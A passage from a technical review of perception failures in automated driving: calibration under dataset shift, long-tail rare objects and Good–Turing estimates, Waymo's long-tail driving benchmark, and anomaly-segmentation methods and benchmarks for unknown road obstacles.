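*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the recent networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a less accurate vision transformer. On ImageNetV2, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older networks but fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the recent ones.

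New pictures reduce accuracy more than confidence, which brings the two closer together in an underconfident network. The recent networks' calibration error therefore fell on ImageNetV2 without any improvement in how they estimate confidence. Temperature scaling can remove the underconfidence. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar pictures from 0.094 to 0.016, but it made another recent network, EVA, worse calibrated on ImageNetV2 than it was without correction. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on pictures of skin lesions and then damaged the test pictures, calibration error rose along with classification error, even in the recent designs. They attribute the recent networks' stability on ImageNet to training on huge numbers of similar pictures.

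Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several networks helped further. For a single network, adding a few unrelated pictures (here textures) to the calibration set helped most. Improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data.

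The error can still be large. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected networks trained on ImageNet photographs had an ECE above 0.55 on sketches. The paper's own training method often brought it below 0.15. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models under simulated cloud, an optical hazard. One model had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 0.403. So confidence can stay too high both when cloud hides the ground and when the picture is clear but unfamiliar.

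### Could a list have prompted these tests?

The checklist covers the difficulties in ObjectNet fairly well. It has entries for unusual orientations, out-of-place objects, viewpoint and occlusion, though occlusion matters little here because ObjectNet's objects are mostly unobstructed. A tester who followed the other entries might well have photographed a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. But the entries would not have led the tester to expect that such a simple change could lower accuracy by 40 points.

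For ImageNetV2, however, no row covers the change in how people chose the images, because that step belongs to none of the checklist's seven locations. The closest rows concern the risk that training data covers too few variants of a task. A reviewer using them would have compared the old pictures with the new ones and found the same classes, the same website and the same years. Another row covers incorrect confidences, but it would not lead a tester to recheck calibration after the source of the pictures had changed.

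Defenders of the checklist can reply that any list could describe such a shift only after the fact. Recht and colleagues could not say which properties made their pictures harder, even though they had the pictures to examine. They suggested object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as candidates for further study. Taori and colleagues note that natural shifts have no precise definition because nobody created them artificially.

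This is a good defence of the missing row, but a checklist can prescribe a test without predicting its result. An entry such as "other people choose the test images" would have been enough, and the guideword "other than" would produce it if "image selection" were a parameter. For a driving system, a second team could pick and label frames from new drives on the same roads. To avoid the error in ImageNetV2, the team should have new annotators check how clear the chosen frames are, because the ratings used to choose them will be too favourable.

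## Road users and objects that look unlike their training examples

Some members of a familiar class look very different from the rest. A person may use a wheelchair or wear a Halloween costume, a truck may lie on its side, and a bicycle may hang upside down from a rack on the back of a car. The network has classes for people, trucks and bicycles, but its training images contained few or no examples like these. In ImageNetV2, even pictures only slightly less typical of their class caused extra errors.

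### Why training neglects rare appearances

A training program reduces a quantity called the *loss*, which measures how wrong the network is. For one picture, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The program adds up the loss over all pictures, so a rare kind of picture contributes little to the total even if the network gets it badly wrong.

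Imagine 10,000 training pictures of people, ten of whom use wheelchairs. The table compares two possible improvements.

| People in the pictures | Number | *p* before | *p* after | Reduction in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or standing | 9,990 | 95% | 96% | 105 |
| Using a wheelchair | 10 | 5% | 100% | 30 |

Slightly more certainty about people the network already recognises reduces the loss more than three times as much as recognising every wheelchair user. A large network can often do both, but it may memorise the ten pictures of wheelchair users, which helps little with new pictures. The problem also barely shows in ordinary test scores, because a network that missed every wheelchair user in a similar test set would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

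### Familiar objects in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured how well networks recognise familiar objects from unfamiliar angles. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, of which 20 were vehicles and 10 were street objects such as a traffic light. The network Inception-v3 correctly named 83% of the pictures rendered from ordinary angles. This was higher than its 77% on ImageNet photographs, so the pictures' artificial look was not a serious obstacle.

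The group then gave each object random positions and rotations in front of a plain background. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of the pictures. Accuracy was low in bright, medium and dark scenes alike. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network had recognised could cause an error. The network was usually less confident when it was wrong, but it still gave the 30 objects 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 70%.

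A network in a car would make errors far less often than this, because random rotations show the underside of a bus as often as its roof, and many of the objects were far from the camera, so they looked small. Later networks also make fewer errors. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites an error rate of 14.5% on random poses for a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million pictures.

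More worryingly, retraining a network on objects in difficult poses did little to help it recognize other objects of the same kind. Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of the 30 objects in such poses to the training data of another network, AlexNet. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%.

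Ollikka and colleagues compared networks with people on 147 pictures of 51 objects, upright or rotated. Each answer was a choice between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
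| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The group had chosen almost half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet got them wrong, which puts other networks at a disadvantage. On the remaining rotated pictures, the five vision networks still averaged only 80%. Gemini largely overcame the difficulty, but it is unclear from the experiment whether its design or its training data made the difference. All the models in the table are now old, but *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that newer image networks, including DINOv3, still generally did worse as the viewpoint moved further from the reference pictures.

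### Children and large vehicles

Similar gaps appear in driving data without any artificial rotation. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators had labelled the apparent age and gender of the people in the images. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The overall gaps were 1.2 points for gender and 0.4 points for skin tone, although at night the detectors missed women more often than men.

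The comparison left out people less than 50 pixels tall and people largely hidden by other objects. The remaining children were probably still smaller in the images than the adults, so their higher miss rate may come from fewer pixels, fewer training examples or both. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) treats children as a rare subclass of pedestrians. It gives a detector partial credit for mistaking a child for an adult, because the detector has at least found a person.

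In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tried to separate *rare* objects from *hard* ones. Rare objects have few similar examples in the training data, while hard ones are far away or heavily hidden, so the detector has little information about them. This closely matches the distinction between learned and optical causes, although their detector used laser data.

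*Average precision* is a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. A detector trained entirely on human labels had an average precision of 60.18 on rare vehicles, such as unusually large ones. Another detector, trained partly on labels produced by software, was about as good on common vehicles but scored only 43.59 on rare ones.

To close this gap, the group used the numbers that the detector computes internally for each object. A second model learned the density *p*(*x*) of the training objects at each position *x* in the space of these numbers, and gave each new object a rareness score of −ln *p*(*x*). People labelled the objects with the highest scores, software labelled the rest, and the group retrained the detector. Selecting about 3% of the remaining data in this way improved results on rare subtypes by 31%, without anyone having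 to name the kinds of vehicle in advance.

### The arithmetic of the long tail

These methods can only select objects that a vehicle has already recorded. Suppose a fleet meets a truck lying on its side once per million kilometres on average. The chance of not meeting one in a million kilometres is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%

If a kind of object or road user appears once every million kilometres on average, a fleet that drives a million kilometres has about a 37% chance of never meeting it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes three million kilometres, which yields only about three examples. If there are 1,000 equally rare kinds, the fleet meets one of them every 1,000 kilometres on average, but after a million kilometres about 370 kinds will still be missing from its records. This is the *long tail*, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

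In practice, nobody knows how many kinds exist. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, works without that number:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all encounters

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 odd encounters and 400 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next odd encounter will be of a new kind is 4%. This is because 400 of the 10,000 encounters match none of the other 9,999, and the next encounter is about as likely to match none of those already recorded. With one odd encounter every 1,000 kilometres, the fleet would meet a new kind every 25,000 kilometres on average. The 4% estimate assumes that future roads resemble past ones, so it is too low for a company about to enter a new city. It also depends on how finely the analysts divide oddities into kinds.

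### Can engineers fix the tail case by case?

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing may not work because of the long tail of rare events. In a talk, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise every million miles. The table shows each world after a billion miles of testing, with the Good–Turing estimate added in the last row.

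| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in testing | Practically all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No more surprises, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Almost 0% | 99% |

Both test fleets started with the same safety record, and each has met about 1,000 surprises. But in the world with many kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and 1,000 successful repairs have made the car only 1% safer. Koopman's example does not show which world is closer to the real one, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. A company with a good log of surprises could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out, by counting how many kinds occurred only once.

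Koopman assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Critics could object that training on an overturned truck might also help a network recognize an overturned van. Waymo's rare-vehicle results support this objection, because extra training on objects selected only for their rarity improved results on rare subtypes in general. Alcorn's retraining experiment is evidence against it, though the experiment used only 30 objects. The benefit would have to spread widely to change Koopman's conclusion. If the 1,000 repairs also fixed half of the kinds not yet seen, the distance between surprises would rise only to about two million miles.

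In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that engineers need to catch only enough cases to make the remaining risk tolerable. He doubts that they will do so soon, partly because new combinations of ordinary things also cause problems. For example, a stop sign held by a construction worker means something different from one on a fixed pole with someone's hand resting on it. He also points out that retraining can fail, citing a school district's unsuccessful effort to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

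School buses are weak evidence for a heavy tail, though, because they are common. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps involve such relatively common situations. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however often it occurs on the road. Almost any error can count as an edge case under this definition, so counting errors cannot show how many kinds of rare situations there are.

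Whatever the answer, he proposes that a car should recognise when it has met something unfamiliar and reduce the risk or ask a remote human assistant for help. This requires the network to have low confidence about unfamiliar objects, but networks are often overconfident about them.

### How Waymo collected its long-tail dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset for *end-to-end* driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into a planned path. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but segments of this length add up to about 22 hours.

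Waymo defined 11 scenario categories, including construction zones, cyclists, special vehicles and debris. Software searched the driving logs using hand-written rules and language models, and people then reviewed the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and reviewers kept about 30% of those, which gives the 0.03% frequency that the paper reports for its scenarios.

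This percentage is the share of miles kept and does not limit how common any single kind of event may be. The trial covered about ten million kilometres, so a sight that occurs once per million kilometres would have appeared about ten times. Many of the categories also concern difficult manoeuvres, such as another car cutting in, rather than unusual appearances. The rules rely on labels from Waymo's existing detection software, so they might never flag a pedestrian whom that software missed. The "Spotlight" category partly avoids this problem because Waymo used the Gemini model to search for particular rare objects.

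To score a planned path, the benchmark compares it with three paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. A plan that stays close to a rated path gets that path's rating. At normal speed, "close" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside these limits, the score is

rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

where *d* is the deviation divided by the permitted deviation. If a plan is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds, it scores 6.3 at that point. If it is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is 8.2. No plan scores below 4. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, give both the overall and the Spotlight scores of ten systems, including these six.

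| System | Overall | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 6.944 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 6.893 |
| RAP | 8.043 | 7.204 |
| DriveMA-2B | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 | 7.169 |

All ten systems scored 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on Spotlight scenes than overall. Rare objects may explain part of this gap, but Waymo hand-picked these scenes because they were challenging, so they may also be harder in other ways. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa) raised the best published overall score to 8.135. The system uses a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and adjusts how strongly this text influences the path.

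*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the driving Waymo recorded scores only 8.13 on the validation scenes. The best systems may therefore be close to that standard, although their scores come from different scenes. A version of the Poutine model trained on ordinary Japanese driving, and on none of Waymo's scenes, scored 7.74 on the validation set, while a version trained on both scored 8.12. Either driving skill transfers well to rare situations, which would support the reply to Koopman, or the score is not very sensitive to them. A car can plan a good path past an odd object without recognising it.

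### How far a longer list could help

The optical checklist nearly covers several of these failures. Row 346, on objects in unusual orientations, would have led to something like Alcorn's experiment. Rows 383 and 455 apply "other than" to an object's shape and texture, which is relevant but doesn't name a specific appearance. Specific names matter in practice. The WildDash team found few pictures for its "variations" cluster, partly because it lacked a search term.

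A team could use entries such as "person using a wheelchair" or "truck on its side" as search terms for pictures, and stage the scenes it can't find. *PMMA* (2026), for example, is a dataset of more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrians who use mobility aids. A short list can also cover many combinations. Ten postures, ten kinds of clothing and ten things to carry take up only 30 entries but combine into 1,000 different pedestrians, from which testers can draw a sample.

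Optical tests sometimes reveal such cases by accident. Koopman's team discovered that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included neither rain nor construction zones. A tester checking for raindrops on the lens would probably have encountered people in yellow raincoats and could have noticed the failure.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) argues that lists of examples cannot cover the variety of situations on the road and do not reflect what a given network has learned. One such list includes traffic jams as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on sale operate only in traffic jams. The paper defines a *corner case* as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so an input stops being a corner case when engineers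 add enough similar examples to that data.

Their definition suits a particular network better than any fixed list does, but only a list can help a team choose objects to photograph before a camera has recorded them. Its coverage is limited. If there were 100,000 equally rare surprises, as in Koopman's example, 1,000 new entries would cover only 1% of them. A team could start with the appearances it can name, count the training examples of each and measure how often the network misses them. People could then inspect the rarest objects in the team's driving logs and add an entry for each new kind. The team could use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next odd object is to be missing from the list.

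## Objects that belong to no trained class

Most networks for street scenes learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes, which include road, car and person but no furniture. They assign one of the 19 to every pixel, so any label they give a sofa that has fallen off a van is wrong. Researchers call the sofa an *out-of-distribution object*, or an anomaly, because its kind is absent from the training data or from the list of classes. A person in a Halloween costume still belongs to the class "person", so the right label exists even if the network doesn't assign it.

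### Sharing out 100% among wrong answers

Suppose a network has only three classes and gives a sofa pixel the scores below. *Softmax*, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the last column.

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 2.7 | 9% |
| Person | 2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| Car | 3 | 20.1 | 67% |

The network labels the sofa a car with 67% confidence. If all three scores were ten points lower, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Low scores for every class could have indicated that the object matches none of them, but softmax discards this information.

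Softmax can still produce low confidence. Three equal scores would give each class 33%, and a designer could treat such an even split as a warning. This would work if networks gave even scores to unfamiliar objects.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network is highly confident about inputs far from those it was trained on. A *ReLU* replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.

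Now take an input *x* and multiply all its values by a growing number *α*. The input moves outwards along a straight line. It can't re-enter a region it has left, since the regions are convex, so it eventually stays in one region for good. From there on, the score of class *k* is

*f*ₖ(*αx*) = *α*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed for that region. As *α* grows, the gaps between the scores grow with it. If the constants *a*ₖ are zero in the sofa example, doubling the input changes the scores from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 4 and 6, which raises the confidence in "car" from 67% to 87%. Multiplying the input by five raises it to 99.3%. For almost every direction, the confidence in some class approaches 100%. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same *v*ₖ within a region, which trained networks almost certainly satisfy. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because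 dividing the scores by a constant only means that *α* has to be larger.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because their pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real pictures. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test pictures. For driving, this measurement matters more than the theorem because a sofa in the road is about as bright as everything around it.

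When the network was also trained to give even probabilities to images of noise, its average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. Training on noise evidently does little to reduce confidence on ordinary objects that resemble the known ones.

### Lost cargo and pasted sofas

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016), from a group at the carmaker Daimler, was the first public dataset of lost cargo. The group placed 37 types of obstacle, such as pallets and tyres, on German streets and car parks and filmed them with a stereo camera. They labelled the obstacles and the free road in 2,104 frames. Nine objects appeared only in the test scenes.

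Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, introduced a test of whether a segmentation network's own uncertainty can reveal objects that belong to no trained class. In one of their examples, a network labelled a tiger in a street "person" with high confidence. They pasted cut-out objects, including sofas, cows and boats, into 1,000 Cityscapes images and kept the answers secret. A second set used new objects from the web and was due to change every three months so that nobody could tune a method to a fixed collection. They also relabelled part of Lost and Found, leaving out scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both.

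A method in this benchmark gives every pixel an anomaly score, and pixels above a threshold count as anomalous. The *false positive rate at 95% recall*, or FPR95, shows how many false alarms a cautious setting causes:

FPR95 = ordinary pixels flagged / all ordinary pixels, at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels

Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. Suppose a tyre covers 3,000 pixels and the rest of the picture has a million. At an FPR95 of 5%, the method flags 2,850 tyre pixels and 50,000 ordinary ones, so only about one flagged pixel in 19 belongs to the tyre. Benchmarks therefore also report average precision, measured here on pixels instead of whole objects.

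The simplest method uses the network's confidence directly:

1. Run the segmentation network on the picture.
2. For each pixel, take the highest of the 19 class probabilities.
3. Subtract it from 1 to get the anomaly score.
4. Flag every pixel whose score is above the threshold.

On the Lost and Found images, this method had an FPR95 of 44.8% and an average precision of 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for random scores. It can miss unknown objects and flag familiar ones, because a network can assign high confidence to a tiger and low confidence to an ordinary wall that looks unlike the walls in Cityscapes.

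An obvious fix is to add a class for "none of these". Blum and colleagues did this, using the regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled as training examples. This halved the FPR95 to 22.1%, but the network's average IoU on normal Cityscapes scenes fell from 80.3% to 70.4%. The unlabelled regions also contain only what happened to be beside European roads, so they are a poor sample of the objects that might fall off a lorry.

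### Real anomalies and whole objects

Edges or lighting can reveal that an object was pasted into an image, so Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) used only real photographs in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 pictures from the web with 26 kinds of anomaly, which can appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 pictures, and only the road area counts toward the score. Anything that blocks the road is treated as an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a known class, so there is no need to decide whether a rickshaw is a kind of car.

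On RoadAnomaly21, the simple confidence method had an FPR95 of 72.0%. The best method of 2021 reached 15.0% after extra training on objects outside the Cityscapes classes, in which it learned to spread its probabilities evenly across those classes when shown something unfamiliar.

The benchmark also counts whole regions, because large objects dominate pixel scores and a method can miss a small object completely with little effect on them. On RoadObstacle21, the best method had an FPR95 of only 0.8%. But at the threshold that gave the best balance of pixel errors, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms, even though an overlap of just over a quarter was enough to count as a detection.

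Most methods in these benchmarks were trained on Cityscapes, so a false alarm in a foreign street could come from the street's unfamiliar look. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from that of unknown objects with ISSU, a dataset from Indian roads. ISSU has 3,436 training images without anomalies, 980 test images from the same sources, and 1,140 labelled frames from dashcam videos. The anomalies include animals, piles of stones, fruit from roadside stalls and deep potholes. The test images also have labels for the 19 known classes.

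One of the tested methods, RbA, flags regions that all the known classes reject. On the same test images, its version with extra outlier training had an FPR95 of 3.9% after training on Indian roads and 80.7% after training on Cityscapes. A method that looked nearly ready for use in one country would therefore flag most ordinary scenery in another. The problem is smaller when only the road surface is scored. PixOOD then had an FPR95 of 4.3% with Indian training and 5.1% with Cityscapes training, probably because road surfaces differ less than roadsides do.

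### How Prior2Former detects an unknown object

In *Prior2Former*, Schmidt, Körner and colleagues (2025) wanted a method that needs no examples of anomalies. They started from a *mask transformer*, a network that first proposes a set of masks, each outlining a possible object or surface, and then gives each mask a class. This design can avoid softmax because it makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each mask about whether a pixel belongs to it, so a pixel can belong to no mask at all.

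For each pixel and each mask, Prior2Former estimates two numbers, *α* for the evidence that the pixel belongs to the mask and *β* for the evidence that it doesn't. (This *α* is unrelated to the scaling factor in the theorem.) They are the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of a probability is. The probability that the pixel belongs to the mask is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Values of 1 and 1 give 50%, as do 100 and 100, but the second estimate is based on much more evidence. During training, the program concentrates on pixels with little evidence.

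To find unknown objects in a new picture, Prior2Former works as follows:

1. It discards masks that it has classified as "no object".
2. For each pixel, it picks the remaining mask with the largest *α*.
3. It multiplies the pixel's probability of belonging to that mask by the mask's highest class probability.
4. It treats pixels with a low product as uncertain and flags those beyond a threshold.
5. It groups the flagged pixels by the similarity of their internal features, so that two unknown objects side by side can come out as two.

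In an invented example, a road pixel with *α* = 40 and *β* = 2 has a 95% probability of belonging to a road mask. If the mask's class probability is 98%, the product is 0.93. For a sofa pixel, the best mask might be that of a nearby car, with *α* = 2 and *β* = 6, which gives a probability of 25%. Even if that mask's class probability for "car" is 90%, the product is only 0.23, so the sofa stands out.

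Prior2Former had mixed results, with an FPR95 of 16.8% on the road area of the Lost and Found images from Fishyscapes but 46.3% on the RoadAnomaly21 validation images. Finding each unknown object separately is harder. In a benchmark for that task, Prior2Former's average precision was 3.2%, compared with 0.2% for the only other listed method that used neither outlier data nor outside models. A method that used both reached 25.2%.

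Schmidt and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate the performance of methods trained with outlier data, because benchmark anomalies often resemble the outliers used in training. The objection is reasonable, since many datasets of everyday objects contain the animals and furniture that also appear in the tests. But a car company has no reason to withhold useful examples from its network. The comparison matters mainly for predicting how the network will respond to an object that resembles none of those examples.

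### Detectors that use language

An *open-vocabulary* detector takes its list of classes as text, so an engineer can add "sofa" without retraining it. It compares parts of the picture with the words, usually using a model such as CLIP. The list is easier to extend but still finite. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) points out that ordinary open-vocabulary methods need a fixed vocabulary when they run, but nobody can list the unknown objects beforehand. Its method, Clipomaly, adds words while running and gives each unknown object a name people can understand.

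Language can also help without any names for the unknown. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe VL-Anomaly, which compares the picture with text about the 19 known classes. Its anomaly score for a pixel is

1 − maxₖ (0.7 × network confidence + 0.2 × match with text + 0.1 × CLIP's match for the whole picture)

where the maximum is over the known classes *k*. The text should help the system recognise clouds as sky and odd-looking bushes as vegetation, which reduces false alarms. The table shows results on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 web photographs, and on 100 Lost and Found images from Fishyscapes. Mask2Anomaly is the same basic design without language.

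| Method | RoadAnomaly, FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, average precision | Lost and Found, FPR95 | Lost and Found, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 71.4% | 15.7% | 44.8% | 1.3% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.2% | 79.7% | 4.4% | 46.0% |
| VL-Anomaly | 12.9% | 79.2% | 8.4% | 69.5% |

Detection has improved greatly since the confidence method, but most of the gain came before language was added. On RoadAnomaly, adding language made almost no difference. On Lost and Found, it raised average precision by more than 23 points but nearly doubled the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). Alarms became more reliable overall, but the hardest objects became harder to detect without false alarms, so a safety engineer might reasonably prefer the version without language.

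Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use language only as a second check. Their program outlines the road, looks for gaps in it, then uses CLIP to discard gaps that match a known class. It needs no retraining or outlier data, and they report consistently strong results on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly.

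General vision-language models are less dependable at locating small things. *WildRoadBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested them on marking road damage in drone photographs. The best commercial models scored less than half the maximum, and every open-source model failed badly on small targets. Fallen cargo is also a small target when seen from a distance, although drone pictures of cracks differ from a driver's view of a fallen sofa.

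### Unknown objects in bad light

For a long time, benchmarks mostly tested unfamiliar objects and poor visibility separately. Blum and colleagues added artificial fog to some pictures, partly to stop methods from comparing them with the original Cityscapes images. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra pictures of obstacles at night and in extreme weather but left them out of their experiments because the pictures differed too much from the training data.

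ISSU allows a comparison. The table gives results for methods trained on Indian roads, where "low light" includes night, dawn, rain and fog.

| Method | Outlier data in training | FPR95, day | FPR95, low light | Average precision, day | Average precision, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 5.6% | 97.4% | 77.1% | 68.0% |
| RbA | Yes | 3.4% | 74.4% | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| Pebal | No | 6.4% | 89.3% | 71.3% | 61.6% |
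| Pebal | Yes | 3.7% | 16.9% | 65.4% | 58.9% |
| PixOOD | No | 32.5% | 60.6% | 34.2% | 5.6% |

RbA without outlier data lost only nine points of average precision in low light, but its FPR95 rose from 5.6% to 97.4%. Most anomalous pixels still scored high, while the hardest few per cent scored lower than almost everything else in the pictures. A car using a threshold low enough to detect those pixels too would treat nearly the whole scene as an obstacle.

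The size of this jump is uncertain. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* lists only 132 of the 980 images as low-light. With so few images, a few large, dark objects could make up more than 5% of all anomalous pixels and determine the FPR95 on their own. The day and low-light images also show different objects.

A different camera can also harm detection as much as darkness does. On the dashcam videos, RbA without outlier data had an FPR95 of 95.8% even by day, although here too the scenes differ.

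These results don't settle whether darkness hinders the detection of unknown objects more than that of known ones. Testers could find out by photographing a sofa and a parked car in the same places by day and at night. If darkness reduces detection of the sofa much more, the two hazards interact. Either way, a team that tests unusual objects only by day, and night driving only with ordinary traffic, will miss failures that occur only when an unusual object appears at night. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) presents another benchmark, ComsAmy, that combines varied weather with varied anomalies.

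### What the checklist has on missing classes

Row 552 of the optical checklist, which covers unexpected objects in general, could easily prompt a tester to put a sofa on a test track, but it would not prompt them to examine the network's list of labels. Guidewords applied to light, air or lenses identify ways the picture of the sofa could get worse, but the network's answer is wrong even when the picture is perfect.

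The guidewords themselves are adequate. If "list of classes" were a parameter, applying the guideword "less" would give an entry for a list with fewer classes than there are kinds of object on the road. That one entry would cover the design weakness, however many kinds of cargo exist. Testing it would still require a varied sample of objects, and Chan and colleagues warn that their own datasets fall far short of representing every possible anomaly.

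The Vienna group also deserves credit for including negative test cases in WildDash, for which "invalid" counts as a correct answer. In 2019 Blum and colleagues knew of no other benchmark that explicitly reported uncertainty on out-of-distribution examples. But each negative case is a whole image, and a network could learn to reject such images and still label a sofa in a normal street as a car.

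### Measuring distance instead of naming

Many engineers would reply that a car needs to detect a solid object in its way but doesn't need to identify it as a sofa. A sensor that measures distance can detect the object without a list of classes.

Pinggera and colleagues built their detector on this principle. For each small patch of the left camera's image, the program fits two surfaces, one roughly level like a road and one roughly upright like the side of a box. It uses each surface to predict where the patch should appear in the right camera's image. If the upright surface gives a more accurate prediction by a set margin, the program reports an obstacle. The detector found objects only 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away.

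At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers those 20 metres in 0.7 seconds. Detecting an object from further away is difficult because it appears smaller in the image. The camera's focal length is 2,300 pixels, so an object 5 centimetres high is about 6 pixels high at 20 metres (2,300 × 0.05 / 20) and about 3 at 40 metres. In the full test, the best settings detected about 40% of the average obstacle's area, with three false alarms per frame. All the methods missed a low piece of square timber, and the evaluation left out objects lower than 5 centimetres as harmless.

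LiDAR and radar measure distance more accurately than cameras, but Pinggera and colleagues noted in 2016 that they typically had low resolution and cost more. These sensors also lose their advantage if their data goes to a detector trained on a fixed list of classes. *ALOOD* (2026) addresses this problem for LiDAR by comparing the detector's features with CLIP's text descriptions of the known classes. Distance alone also isn't enough to decide how a car should respond, since braking hard for an empty plastic bag can cause a crash.

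Cameras can supply both kinds of evidence. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), a follow-up to Lost and Found, combines stereo geometry with a network trained to recognise small obstacles of any type by their appearance. The stereo part produces no detection for patches with too little texture, so glare and darkness can disable it. A team that adds stereo cameras to catch unknown objects therefore needs the checklist's entries on overexposure, underexposure and missing texture.

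## Can a failure be traced to a physical cause in the image?

When a car's software misses an unusual truck in fog, an engineer needs to know whether the fog or the truck caused the error in order to decide whether the company should look for a better sensor or collect more pictures of trucks. Engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch have argued that a network's failures may not have causes that people can name, such as fog or an unusual truck.

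### The argument that failures lie in pixel data

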